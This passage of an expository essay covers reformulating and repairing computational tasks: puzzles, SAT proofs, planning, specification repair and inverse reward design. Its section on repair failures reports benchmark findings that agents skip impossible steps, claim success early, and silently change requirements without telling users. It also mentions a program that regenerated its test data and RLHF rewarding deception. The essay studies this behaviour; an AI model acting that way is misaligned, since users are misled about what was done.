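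The obvious representation names each person and records which bank they are on. With six people and a boat, that makes 2⁷ = 128 possible states. But the rules depend only on how many people of each kind are in each place, so Amarel replaced the names with the number of missionaries on the left bank, the number of cannibals there, and a 1 or 0 for whether the boat is there. This leaves 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. The reduction grows quickly with the size of the puzzle. For nine missionaries and nine cannibals, there are 524,288 states with names and 200 with counts.

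Another change removed the rule against cannibals outnumbering missionaries in the boat. Amarel proved that if both banks are safe before and after a crossing, the boat is safe too, so a program can treat each crossing as a single move and never check the boat. The proof relies on the two groups being equal in size. Suppose there are five missionaries, three cannibals and a boat for three, and everyone is on the left bank except two missionaries. If one missionary and two cannibals cross, both banks are safe before and after, but the cannibals outnumber the missionary in the boat, and a program that didn't check the boat would accept the crossing.

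Amarel also showed that a valid schedule remains valid if it is run backwards with the banks swapped. A search can therefore stop about halfway and complete the schedule with a mirror image of the first half. Finally, Amarel combined crossings into longer moves between a few critical situations. With a boat for k people, at most 5 + k situations remain, however many people want to cross. For nine missionaries, nine cannibals and a boat for four, this reduces the number of situations from 200 to at most 9.

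The switch to counts and the removal of the boat rule came from examining the puzzle's conditions, while the last two changes came from studying diagrams of the search. Amarel thought machines of the time could already prove a rule redundant, but that finding useful patterns and representations was harder.

### The mutilated chessboard

A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares, and the task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover them. The missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, and no covering exists.

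A program that tries placements doesn't represent the squares' colours, so it can't count them. It puts down dominoes until it can't cover some square, then backs up and tries a different placement. A complete chessboard has almost 13 million coverings, which gives some idea of how many near-misses the program may have to rule out.

*Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) describes how automated reasoners have dealt with the problem. The usual encoding has a true-or-false variable for each possible domino position and requires exactly one domino to cover each square. A SAT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, must then prove that none exist. Any proof by resolution, a basic method that combines two clauses to derive a third, must grow exponentially with the size of the board. On a 20 × 20 board, the solver Kissat produced a proof of more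 than 65 million clauses.

Computers can check the colour argument if someone supplies it. Paulson (1996) verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle and called the exercise "an object lesson in choosing a good formalization." *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019) describes the abstraction behind the argument as hard for automated reasoners to discover, and presents a different short argument that is easier for them to compute. Its authors noticed this second argument while studying proofs that one of their tools had found.

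*Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) gets a large speed-up by processing the board one column at a time. According to the paper, this only changes the order in which the solver combines the same constraints, so it isn't a reformulation.

Bryant and colleagues combine the column-by-column method with counting. On an 8 × 8 board whose missing corners are white, it works like this:

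1. The first column has three white squares and four black ones. Vertical dominoes cover one of each, so among the horizontal dominoes that extend into the second column, one more starts on black than on white.
2. Colours alternate along a row, so these dominoes cover one more white square than black in the second column. That column has four of each, so the dominoes leaving it again start on one more black square than white. The same happens in every column up to the seventh.
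3. The last column has three white squares and four black ones, and the incoming dominoes cover one more white than black. This leaves two more black squares than white, which vertical dominoes can't cover.

The program only needs to keep these counts modulo 3 (the remainder after division by 3). Modulo 2 wouldn't work, because the final mismatch of two would count as zero. The proof then reaches a million clauses only at about n = 140 on an n × n board. Proving once that a block of the board preserves the count, and then reusing that result, raises that size to n = 384. For boards of about that size and larger, the proof is shorter than the formula that states the problem. Checking the proof is now the bottleneck, because the standard tools become impractically slow beyond n = 420.

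### Automating reformulation in planning

Researchers in automated planning have tried to automate such changes. *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning* (Alarnaouti, Baryannis and Vallati, 2023) reviews 54 studies and illustrates the methods with a two-gripper robot that must carry four balls from one room to another.

One method replaces identical objects with counts, as Amarel did with the missionaries. When four named balls are all in the two rooms, they can be distributed in 2⁴ = 16 ways, but there are only five possible counts for the first room, from 0 to 4. With 20 balls, more than a million distributions become 21 counts. The planner's instruction to pick up "a ball" is easy to carry out because any ball will do. The method doesn't apply if the goal requires a particular ball to end up in the second room, because the counts don't record which ball is where.

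A macro combines several actions into one, such as "pick up a ball, move to the other room and drop it". Macros reduce the number of steps in a plan but give the planner more actions to consider at each step, which can slow it down. Some systems therefore delete the original actions once a macro covers them. In the gripper example, Alarnaouti and colleagues point out that deleting "pick" and "drop" still leaves every ordinary delivery task solvable, but the robot can then carry only one ball at a time. Moving four balls takes 15 of the original actions instead of 11, so a planner required to find the shortest plan would now give a wrong answer. Deleting the original actions, unlike adding the macro, is therefore more than a reformulation, because it removes some of the solutions.

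Entanglements are restrictions that exclude actions unlikely to be useful. For the robot, one could be "pick up a ball only in the room where it started". This stops the planner from searching through plans in which the robot carries delivered balls back. But if one robot had to leave a ball in a corridor for another to collect, the same restriction would make the task impossible. Finding entanglements exactly is as hard as solving the planning task, so programs use approximations, which can rule out some or all of the plans that solve the task.

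The least intrusive method only changes the order in which a task description lists its actions, conditions and effects. The order has no meaning, so the solutions stay exactly the same, but it can influence which of several equally promising options a planner tries first. A simple block-stacking domain has about 1.7 trillion possible orderings. Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*, tested 12 planners on 13 domains with 20 problems each, using 50 random orderings of each domain:

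| Planner | Solved with the worst orderings | Typical result | Solved with the best orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 67 | 83 | 104 |
| Jasper | 96 | 101 | 133 |
| Mercury | 103 | 104 | 107 |
| Cedalion | 144 | 144 | 145 |

Mercury and Cedalion are probably less sensitive to ordering because they are built on a system that sorts the actions alphabetically before it starts. The best and worst columns use orderings chosen for each domain after the results were known, so they show the range of possible outcomes, not what a user should expect. Still, favourable orderings could have moved Probe from eighth place to second, and unfavourable ones to eleventh. A planner's failure on one description of a task is therefore weak evidence that the task is hard.

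Vallati and colleagues report that a good order made planners up to 25 times faster, and that moving a single macro could change the running time by up to a factor of 1,000. Alarnaouti and colleagues don't compare the speed-ups from different methods, because the studies used different problems, planners and computers.

### Why no reformulation helps with everything

If planning has no quick general method, as most computer scientists believe, then no quick translation can turn every planning task into an easy problem, because translating the task and solving the result would itself be a quick method for planning. Any translation must therefore be slow, produce an enormous problem, or lead to a problem that is also hard. Translating planning into an equally hard problem may let a user take advantage of better software, but it doesn't make the worst cases easier.

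If the user wants the plan itself, a further obstacle is that a short task description can require an extremely long plan, as *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2012) shows. In one of its examples, a binary counter, action aᵢ changes bit i from 0 to 1 and sets all the lower bits back to 0. With 50 bits, counting from zero to the maximum takes 2⁵⁰ − 1 steps, or about a quadrillion. No reformulation can avoid the time it takes to write out every step.

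Macros avoid this problem for the counter. Let m₁ be the action a₁, let m₂ be "m₁, a₂, m₁", let m₃ be "m₂, a₃, m₂", and so on. The macro m₅₀ is then the whole plan, described in 50 short definitions. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that macros can't always compress a long plan, and that any general method for doing so is unlikely to exist. They also conclude that reformulation doesn't seem able to make planning easier in general, even when the only question is whether a plan exists.

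These results concern planning in general, so they don't rule out large reductions in work on particular kinds of task. The river-crossing puzzle becomes easy because its people are interchangeable and its schedules are reversible, and a method that exploits those properties won't help with a task that lacks them.

### Reformulation by AI systems

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) tested whether an AI agent can find such structure by itself. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write new SAT solvers for each of 189 families of logical formulas, where the formulas in a family share a source. They gave the agent 80% of the formulas and kept the rest for testing. Many of the solvers reconstruct the problem behind the formula and solve that instead. One detects that a formula is about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves that the board has too few rows for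 them.

The new solvers beat the best of four competition-winning solvers on 121 of the 189 families. On average they were 12 times faster, or 5 times faster including the time to check the answers. Each cost about $37 to produce. On one family, the reformulation made the solver 917 times faster at producing an answer, but its proofs took so long to check that the whole process was more than three times slower.

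Green and colleagues checked every answer against the original formula, so they didn't have to prove that each solver had interpreted its formulas correctly. If a solver reports that the formula can be true, a program substitutes the solver's values and tests them. If it reports that the formula can't be true, it has to supply a proof, and a formally verified program checks each step. These checks make it practical to use a reformulation that nobody has proved equivalent, since they prevent wrong answers from being accepted, though a mistaken reformulation can still waste time.

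Changing how a formula is written can make a solver waste a great deal of time, even when the formula's meaning stays the same. In a family about colouring graphs, one test formula had renamed variables and reordered clauses, and the agent had seen no example of this. That formula made the solver's score on the family about 10,000 times worse than the baseline's. With it left out, the solver beat the baseline. Most solvers check whether a formula has the structure they expect, and stop if it doesn't. When Green and colleagues ran each solver on all the other families, the checkers rejected answers for only seven combinations of solver and family.

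### Testing whether two optimisation models are equivalent

Language models also write and rewrite optimisation models. Checking an answer against the original is harder here, because a schedule that satisfies the original constraints may still not be the best one. The simplest test of equivalence is to solve both versions and compare their best values, but this can miss serious errors.

The factory robot, for example, had to start bolting (B) three time units after casting (C). With starting times from 1 to 4, that forced C = 1 and B = 4, so a correct reformulation has a single variable, the drilling time D, which may be 2 or 3. Suppose a language model omits the rule that casting and drilling can't start together, and so also allows D = 1. If the objective is to start drilling as late as possible, both versions give D = 3 and the comparison doesn't reveal the error. An objective of starting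 as early as possible would reveal it, because the faulty version gives D = 1 and the correct one gives D = 2.

Even the correct reformulation holds only for these data. If the jobs may also start at time 5, the robot can drill at 1, cast at 2 and bolt at 5. A version that fixes C = 1 and B = 4 would exclude this schedule. Testing the two versions on several sets of data and several objectives catches more errors, but it doesn't prove that they agree on untested cases.

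A stronger test uses a translation from solutions of the new model to solutions of the old one. For the original factory, the translation turns D into the full schedule (1, D, 4). The checker must show that every solution of the new model becomes a valid solution of the old one with the same objective value, and that the new model keeps at least one of the old model's best solutions. If the first condition fails, the new model may return an invalid schedule. If only the second fails, the schedule will be valid but may not be the best, as with the robot that can carry only one ball. A language model can propose the translation, but both conditions still need a proof or an exhaustive check.

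### Erdős problem 1026

In December 2025, mathematicians working with AI systems recast Erdős problem 1026 as a question about packing squares. In one reading of the problem, someone writes n different positive numbers in a row. A player then selects some of them, keeping their order, so that the selected numbers only rise or only fall. The goal is to find the largest share of the row's total that the player can always get.

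The problem becomes geometric if each number x is drawn as a square of side x. The square's right edge is at the largest sum of any rising selection that ends with x, and its top edge is at the largest sum of any falling selection that ends with x. If the later of two numbers in the row is larger, it can extend every rising selection that ends with the earlier one, so its square lies entirely to the right of the earlier square. If the later number is smaller, its square lies entirely above. The squares therefore never overlap, and they all fit inside a large square whose side S is the best sum the player can get.

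For the row 3, 4, 1, 2, the best selection is 3 and 4, so S = 7. The four small squares have a total area of 9 + 16 + 1 + 4 = 30, and they fit inside a square of area 49.

In general, the areas of the small squares add up to at most S². A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) says that the square of the total of n numbers is at most n times the sum of their squares. Together these give

S ≥ (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n.

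With four numbers, the player can always get at least half. No larger share is guaranteed, because four nearly equal numbers can be arranged in the pattern 3, 4, 1, 2, where no rising or falling selection has more than two numbers.

With five numbers, the area argument guarantees only 1/√5, or about 45%. But by an existing theorem, if k² + 1 squares fit inside a square of side 1, with their sides parallel to its sides, their side lengths add up to at most k. Five squares inside a square of side S therefore have a total side length of at most 2S, so the player can still get half. This is again the best possible guarantee, since the fifth number may be tiny.

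The two questions are not equivalent, because every row of numbers gives a packing but some packings don't come from any row. For instance, the square for the first number always sits in the bottom left corner, so a packing that leaves this corner empty can't come from a row. Translating rows into packings is enough to prove that the player can always get a certain share. Showing that no larger share is guaranteed requires an actual row of numbers, such as the four nearly equal ones, not just a packing.

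## Changing the task when it cannot be done as stated

Reformulating a task leaves its set of solutions unchanged, so a task with no solution has to be repaired instead. Repair can mean weakening a requirement, assuming more about the environment, changing the starting conditions, or replacing the goal.

### The smallest repairs of the hotel request

If the $450 covers the whole stay, no hotel satisfies the request. Three repairs would fix this while changing as little as possible:

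- Allow a distance of 1.5 km. Hotel C then qualifies at exactly $450.
- Allow a total of $570. Hotel B then qualifies.
- Stay two nights instead of three. Hotel B then costs $380.

Allowing 3 km would also admit hotel A, but that is a bigger change than necessary. A solver can find the three repairs but can't rank them, because the request doesn't specify how to weigh half a kilometre against $120 or a night's stay.

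When the only option is to drop whole requirements, a repair must drop at least one from each core, so the cores determine the smallest repairs. In the earlier example about breakfast and a balcony, the cores were {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, where requirement 1 was breakfast. Dropping 1 resolves both conflicts, while keeping it means dropping 2 and either 3 or 4. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a planner with language-model agents that uses this relationship to answer users' questions. If a user asks why a task is unsolvable, the system lists the conflicts, and if the user asks how to make it solvable, it lists the smallest sets of goals to give up.

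Numerical limits allow finer repairs. The travel planner in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) looks for the smallest sufficient change to each part of a request separately. It finds the necessary budget to within 0.2%, removes days from the end of the trip, or moves the trip by up to six months. It runs the whole planner on each candidate, so every repair it offers has a plan. But changing one thing at a time can miss good compromises. Suppose a fourth hotel were 1.1 km from the conference and cost $460 in total. Many users would prefer it to all three repairs above, but it requires small changes to both the distance and the budget.

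Another method starts with a solution that violates constraints. In *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025), a language model writes a program that checks a proposed set of delivery routes against every constraint and calculates how much each constraint would have to be relaxed to make those routes valid. For three nights at hotel B, this method would suggest a budget of $570. For hotel C, it would suggest a distance of 1.5 km, so the advice depends on the starting solution.

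### Adding an assumption about the environment

A specification for a system that responds to its environment may be unrealizable because the environment has too much freedom. The usual way to find a suitable assumption is a loop:

1. Find a winning strategy for the environment (a counterstrategy).
2. Derive an assumption that rules this strategy out.
3. Add the assumption and test whether the specification is now realizable.
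4. If it isn't, repeat with the environment's new winning strategy.

Ye and Ruess's doorbell specification is unrealizable because a visitor can press the button at two steps in a row. The assumption G(a → X ¬a) rules this out. Under this assumption, a bell that rings exactly one step after each press is also silent for the required step after every ring. For example, if a visitor presses at step 1, the bell rings at step 2, and since nobody presses at step 2, it can be silent at step 3.

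Ye and Ruess's own algorithm derives the assumption from a failed consistency check, without computing a winning strategy. It first produces the assumption that the visitor presses at a step exactly when they didn't press at the step before, which would require them to press at every second step forever. This is stronger than necessary, so Ye and Ruess keep only the half that forbids consecutive presses. Weaker assumptions are generally better because the system then works in more environments.

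Some specifications need several rounds of added assumptions. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019) gives an example in which the environment can send a "clear" signal. The system must mark its data as invalid while the signal is on, and must grant access to valid data infinitely often. The environment can win by leaving the signal on forever, so the method first adds the assumption that the signal is off infinitely often. The environment can still win by turning the signal on at certain steps after the data were invalid. The second assumption forbids the signal immediately after any step with invalid data, which makes the specification realizable. It also prevents the environment from leaving the signal on forever, so the first assumption is unnecessary.

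### How the methods compare

In the worst case, the number of rounds can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2017) uses interpolation to try to reduce this number. Interpolation extracts an explanation of why two formulas contradict each other, in this case one describing the environment's behaviour and one describing the guarantees it defeats. Negating the explanation gives the new assumption. If every new assumption resolves a core, the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the number of cores. The method needed one round for a lift and at most three, two and seven rounds for three versions of a chip-communication protocol.

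Earlier methods fill in templates using variables that the user may have to choose. Cavezza and Alrajeh show that these methods can produce assumptions that rule out the latest winning strategy without resolving any core. When both methods use the same variables, template assumptions can also be stronger than those from interpolation. If the environment's strategy can go from one state to several others, the template forbids all of those moves, while interpolation forbids only one. Cavezza and Alrajeh don't report how many rounds the earlier methods need, so their case that interpolation needs fewer rests mainly on the theoretical argument.

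The 2019 paper compares ways of searching through possible assumptions. The basic search only adds assumptions, a second version also removes any that later ones make redundant, and a hybrid explores both kinds of result. The table shows how many solutions each found in 24 hours, with the most common number of assumptions per solution in brackets.

| Specification | Adding only | Removing redundant assumptions | Hybrid |
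|---|---|---|---|
| Chip protocol, 2 devices | 84 (4) | 59 (2) | 229 (2) |
| Chip protocol, 4 devices | 48 (4) | 24 (3) | 93 (4) |
| Chip protocol, 8 devices | 10 (4) | 0 | 3 (4) |
| Colour-sorting robot | 28 (5) | 22 (1) | 59 (6) |
| Self-balancing robot | 896 (3) | 483 (2) | 680 (2) |
| Humanoid robot | 150 (3) | 36 (1) | 164 (2) |

Removing redundant assumptions produced shorter solutions but fewer of them, and none for the largest protocol. A shorter solution isn't necessarily weaker, because one assumption can be more restrictive than three mild ones. It is certain to be at least as weak only if the longer solution contains all of the shorter one's assumptions. For the colour-sorting robot, 26 of the basic search's 28 solutions contained all the assumptions of a shorter solution, but for the self-balancing robot only 43 of 896 did.

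Engineers can also weaken the guarantees. For the arbiter whose resource could stay unavailable forever, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest letting program 1 wait as long as the resource is unavailable or program 2 has access, and vice versa. This needs no assumption about availability, but it weakens the guarantees more than the conflict requires. Taken literally, it allows the arbiter to grant program 2 access forever while program 1 waits, even if the resource is always available.

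### Excuses: changing the starting conditions

Suppose a household robot is in the living room, the kitchen door is locked, and someone tells it to tidy the kitchen table. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) argues that the robot should explain that it could do the job if the door were unlocked, rather than only report failure. The paper calls such a change to the initial state an excuse. An excuse may add objects, such as a spare key, but it may not alter facts that could directly make the goal true. Otherwise, "if the table were already tidy" would always count as an excuse.

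In their main example, a robot in room 0 has to reach room 1. The doors from room 0 to rooms 1 and 2 are both locked. The key to room 1 is in room 2, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. Göbelbecker and colleagues define three increasingly strict standards:

- An excuse is acceptable if no smaller part of it would be enough. Moving both keys to room 0 fails this test, because moving either one would do.
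- An acceptable excuse is good if no better excuse explains it. "The door to room 1 is unlocked" isn't good, because the robot could unlock that door itself if the key were in room 0.
- A good excuse is perfect if it has the lowest cost, given a cost for changing each fact.

Sometimes two excuses explain each other. If the door to room 2 were unlocked, the robot could eventually collect both keys, and if it had the key to room 2, it could unlock that door. Göbelbecker and colleagues count both excuses as good.

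Deciding whether an excuse exists is about as hard as planning if the number of new objects is suitably limited. Without such a limit, no algorithm can decide this for every task in an expressive class of planning problems.

An excuse keeps the user's goal intact, but someone still has to make the change it describes, such as unlocking a door, so it is most useful as a request for help. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023) describes how researchers later extended the idea to other parts of the planning model. In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) survey methods that change the available actions and find none that creates entirely new actions.

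*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for robot controllers. In one example, a robot is carrying a full cup, on the assumption that cups become full or empty only on tables. The cup unexpectedly empties on the way to an area where empty cups are forbidden. A language model proposes a new skill, such as driving back to put the cup down for a refill. A formal checker then tests whether the specification is realizable with that skill. If it isn't, the language model gets a description of the problem and tries again. Meng and colleagues demonstrate the method on 12 violated assumptions. The check prevents the robot from adopting a skill that fails in the formal model of the workspace, but it can't detect differences between that model and the actual workspace.

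### Dropping or replacing goals

Göbelbecker and colleagues didn't count dropping a goal as an excuse, but it is often sensible. In oversubscription planning, each goal has a value or a penalty for missing it, and the planner chooses the best set it can achieve. Pozanco and colleagues give the example of a truck that has two packages to deliver and has used more fuel than expected. Suppose it has enough fuel for 10 km, and delivering package 1 takes 6 km, package 2 takes 8 km, and both take 12 km. If the penalty for a missed delivery is $50 for package 1 and $90 for package 2, the planner delivers package 2.

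This approach is limited because someone must list the permitted goals in advance. The truck could also leave both packages at a place between their destinations, but the planner will consider this only if it is on the list. In 2023, Pozanco and colleagues published a method that needs no list. It scores each candidate goal by its distance from the original goal, its consistency with the actions already taken, and the cost of reaching it. Someone still has to choose the weights for these three criteria, and different weights can lead to different goals.

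Goal reasoning goes further, because the agent creates or changes goals as events unfold. For example, a robot might switch to a fast-charging station it discovers on the way. To do this well, an agent needs to know what a goal is for. In Cox's house of blocks, the pyramid is there to keep out rain. An agent that knew this, and not just the goal "put the pyramid on the stack", could look for another cover if the pyramid were missing.

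The survey finds that work on goal-driven agents doesn't explicitly evaluate several alternative goals. Few planning systems combine even two kinds of repair, so the planner for a delivery truck short of fuel probably couldn't compare delivering one package with asking for more fuel.

### Three ways a repair can fail

An added assumption may be false. If a specification assumes that visitors never press the doorbell twice in a row, and one does, it no longer requires anything of the bell. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) warns that engineers may choose assumptions because they make a specification realizable, not because they describe the real environment.

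Georgescu and colleagues give the example of an arbiter for a communication channel that assumes the channel is never locked. When someone locks it, the assumption has to change. An earlier method dropped the assumption, along with the rule against granting access to a locked channel. Georgescu and colleagues suggest two replacement assumptions that would preserve every guarantee: the channel is unlocked infinitely often, or it is unlocked whenever the arbiter grants access. Neither implies the other, so a preference for weaker assumptions doesn't determine which to choose.

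However, the second assumption is logically equivalent to the rule against granting access while the channel is locked. This repair would therefore keep the guarantee in the specification but assume what the arbiter was supposed to ensure.

An assumption can also be so strong that it makes the task trivial. In Cavezza and Alrajeh's lift example, the lift can't visit every floor if nobody presses a button. One of the three alternative assumptions their method proposed was that somebody is pressing a button at the start, but the specification already assumed that nobody was. No environment can satisfy both assumptions, so even a lift that never moved would meet the repaired specification. They point out the contradiction but still count this as one of three successful repairs.

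The program in the 2019 paper rejects contradictory assumptions, which made up 401 of the 1,980 candidates in the basic search for the self-balancing robot. This check doesn't catch every empty task. The assumption that nobody ever presses the doorbell is consistent and makes the doorbell specification realizable, but a vacuity check would reveal that the bell then never has to ring.

Finally, the user may never learn that the agent changed the task. An agent could book hotel C and report that it had found a room near the conference. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that agents often skip impossible steps or claim success too early, even when the conflict is clear from their context and they have a way to report it. Translators do something similar when they silently correct false statements.

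Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks. They distinguish four responses to requirements that can't all be met:

- explaining the conflict and offering a feasible alternative;
- explaining the conflict without offering an alternative;
- switching to a feasible version without clearly stating that the original was impossible;
- giving an answer that appears to satisfy the request but violates or changes a requirement without disclosing it.

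GPT and Claude models generally gave the first response, though some smaller ones did not. Qwen models, and especially Google's models, more often gave the last. A language model classified the responses, and its classifications matched the majority of human judges about 84% of the time across all the behaviours in the study. When asked how they usually behave, the models correctly described their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 aspects studied, so asking a model is a poor substitute for observing it.

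### Who may approve a repair

Who should approve a repair depends on what it changes. A user can agree to pay $570 for a room, unless an employer set the $450 limit. An excuse, which changes the situation, needs the cooperation of someone who can make that change, such as the person with the key. An assumption about visitors needs evidence from someone who knows how they behave, because approval won't make it true.

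When a repair changes what the user asked for, the safest method is to let the user choose. In *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026), a language model proposes the smallest relaxations for each conflict and explains them to the user. This repeats until no conflicts remain. Because the model treats each conflict separately, the user may give up more than necessary. In the breakfast example, they might drop requirement 2 to resolve one conflict and requirement 3 to resolve the other, although dropping requirement 1 alone would resolve both.

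Agents also have to carry out the approved repair correctly. *HoosierHelp* (2026) tests agents that help people find social services. When no service matches, the agent must ask whether it can relax a particular constraint, then change only that constraint and search again. Every model did substantially worse on these cases. Many agents gave up after the empty result, broadened the search too far, or dropped other requirements when they retried.

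Users can give an agent permission in advance to change a task. *Trip+* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, allows an agent to proceed if the user has already said which requirement has priority or may be relaxed. Otherwise the agent must ask. Liu and colleagues similarly give an agent no credit for abstaining if it resolves a contradiction in a request by itself without mentioning it. Advance permission makes asking unnecessary, but only for conflicts that the user foresaw.

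A riskier option is for the agent to infer the user's priorities and choose a repair. Kurmaz (2026), in *AWARE-US*, tested this with searches for cars that returned no results. Each simulated user had hidden priorities, and the agent was supposed to relax the least important constraint. In one set of searches, dropping any one of four constraints would produce a match, so a random choice would be right 25% of the time. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the methods made the right choice at these rates:

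| How the agent chose the constraint | Right choice |
|---|---|
| Solver-style repair, without preferences | 10% |
| Drop that left the fewest cars | 12.5% |
| Importance inferred from the whole conversation | 40% |
| Importance inferred separately from each answer | 55% |

The solver-style method always found a car to recommend, but usually by relaxing the wrong constraint. Kurmaz concludes that the smallest change often isn't the one the user would mind least. That is plausible, but the solver-style method was a weak baseline. In another set of searches, dropping one particular constraint of the four was the only way to produce a match. A solver could have found that constraint by testing all four, without knowing any preferences, but this method chose it only 15% of the time.

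Even after training on such cases, the best version of Qwen3-8B relaxed the right constraint in only 56% of the test searches. Larger models may do better, but inferences this unreliable are more suited to choosing which repair to suggest first than to changing the task without the user's consent.

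## Inferring the intended task from an imperfect statement

When a user isn't available to approve a repair or explain an ambiguous phrase, an agent has to infer the intended task from the evidence it has, including the specification itself. On this view, "up to $450" is evidence of the user's budget rather than a definition of it, and the agent can infer the budget by considering what budget would lead someone to write that phrase.

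### Bayes' rule over readings

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each reading after the agent has seen the words:

P(reading | words) = P(words | reading) × P(reading) / P(words).

The prior, P(reading), is how plausible the reading was before the request arrived. It can come from the user's earlier bookings or from what people usually spend. The likelihood, P(words | reading), is the chance that someone who meant this reading would have chosen these words. It comes from knowledge of how people express themselves. Dividing by P(words), which is the same for every reading, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

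Suppose 60% of similar users set a limit for the whole stay and 40% set one for each night. Someone with a total limit might write "for three nights, up to $450" half of the time. Someone with a nightly limit might write this without adding "a night" only 10% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the total limit and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the nightly one, so a user who writes this means a total limit with probability 0.30/0.34, or about 88%.

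The more probable reading changes if the user knows the local prices. No hotel within 1 km costs $450 or less for three nights, so a well-informed user would rarely set that total limit. If the likelihood falls from 50% to 5%, the products become 0.03 for the total limit and 0.04 for the nightly limit, which is now slightly more probable. The best reading of a request can therefore depend on what the writer knew.

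### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to robots. A designer tells a robot what to achieve by writing a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. The robot normally treats that function as the definition of its task. The paper instead treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward function the better the behaviour it produces in the situations they had in mind.

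Let s be the stated reward, w the true one and M the environment the designer was thinking of. The robot's behaviour has measurable features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and w gives each feature a weight. If φ(s, M) is the average of these features when the robot follows s in M, the likelihood is

P(s | w, M) = exp(β w·φ(s, M)) / Z(w).

Here w·φ(s, M) is the true value of the behaviour that s produces. The number β expresses how competent the designer is, and with β = 0 the designer picks a reward at random. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have stated. Bayes' rule then gives

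P(w | s, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(s, M)) / Z(w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

In the paper's main example, an engineer, Alice, designs a robot, Rob, to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She doesn't think of lava. Suppose her reward is −1 for each square of dirt, −3 for grass and 0 for lava, and that on her map Rob can cross either eight squares of dirt or four of grass. Her reward sends Rob over the dirt. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume her only alternative was a reward that would send Rob over the grass, and let β be 0.5.

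| Possible true reward (dirt, grass, lava) | True value of the dirt route | True value of the grass route | Chance that Alice states her reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, 0 | −8 | −12 | 88% |
| −1, −3, −100 | −8 | −12 | 88% |
| −1, −3, +100 | −8 | −12 | 88% |
| −3, −1, 0 | −24 | −4 | 0.005% |

Alice's statement is strong evidence that she doesn't prefer grass, since a designer who preferred it would have had little reason to send Rob over the dirt. But it is no evidence about lava, because her map had none, so all three lava weights produce the same behaviour there. The weights' relative probabilities stay as they were in the prior, even though she wrote 0 for lava.

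Suppose Rob must now choose between a short route that crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour that crosses nine squares of dirt. Taken literally, Alice's reward gives −4 for the short route and −9 for the detour, so Rob drives into the lava. He might do so even if he knew that the lava weight was uncertain. If the three possible lava weights are equally likely, they average 0, and a robot that maximises average reward still takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −104 for the short route and −9 for the detour, so Rob takes the detour. They acknowledge that such caution also makes a robot avoid good things its designer didn't anticipate, such as a giant pot of gold.

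In simulations, this method made robots enter lava much less often than literal interpretation did. It worked even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. No human designers took part, so the experiments don't show whether people's mistakes fit the likelihood the method assumes.

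The same reasoning applies to the key-value store that regenerated its test data. The people who wrote its requirements had in mind only programs that store what clients give them, and the requirements were adequate for those programs. As in the lava example, the requirements are no evidence that a program that stores nothing is acceptable.

To reason in this way, an agent must know which situations the author considered. A robot's designer can provide the training map, but a person requesting a hotel doesn't list the cases they thought about. Designers can also provide more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) studies this approach and treats each reward as an observation of the same true reward. The reward written for an environment with lava would then be evidence of how the designer wants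 the robot to treat lava.

### Assistance games

Inverse reward design starts from a finished statement. In an assistance game, the evidence keeps arriving while the person and the machine work together. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on parameters θ that only the human knows. At time t the state is sₜ, the human does hₜ, the assistant does aₜ, and both try to maximise the expected value of

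R(s₁, h₁, a₁; θ) + γR(s₂, h₂, a₂; θ) + γ²R(s₃, h₃, a₃; θ) + … ,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The assistant can do well only by learning about θ from what the human does.

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give responses that people rate highly. That training can reward deception because raters can be fooled, and it discourages clarifying questions because raters judge one response at a time. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the human's actual goal, so the model gains nothing by fooling the human.

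Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game based on Minecraft that has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is either empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The assistant can't see the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

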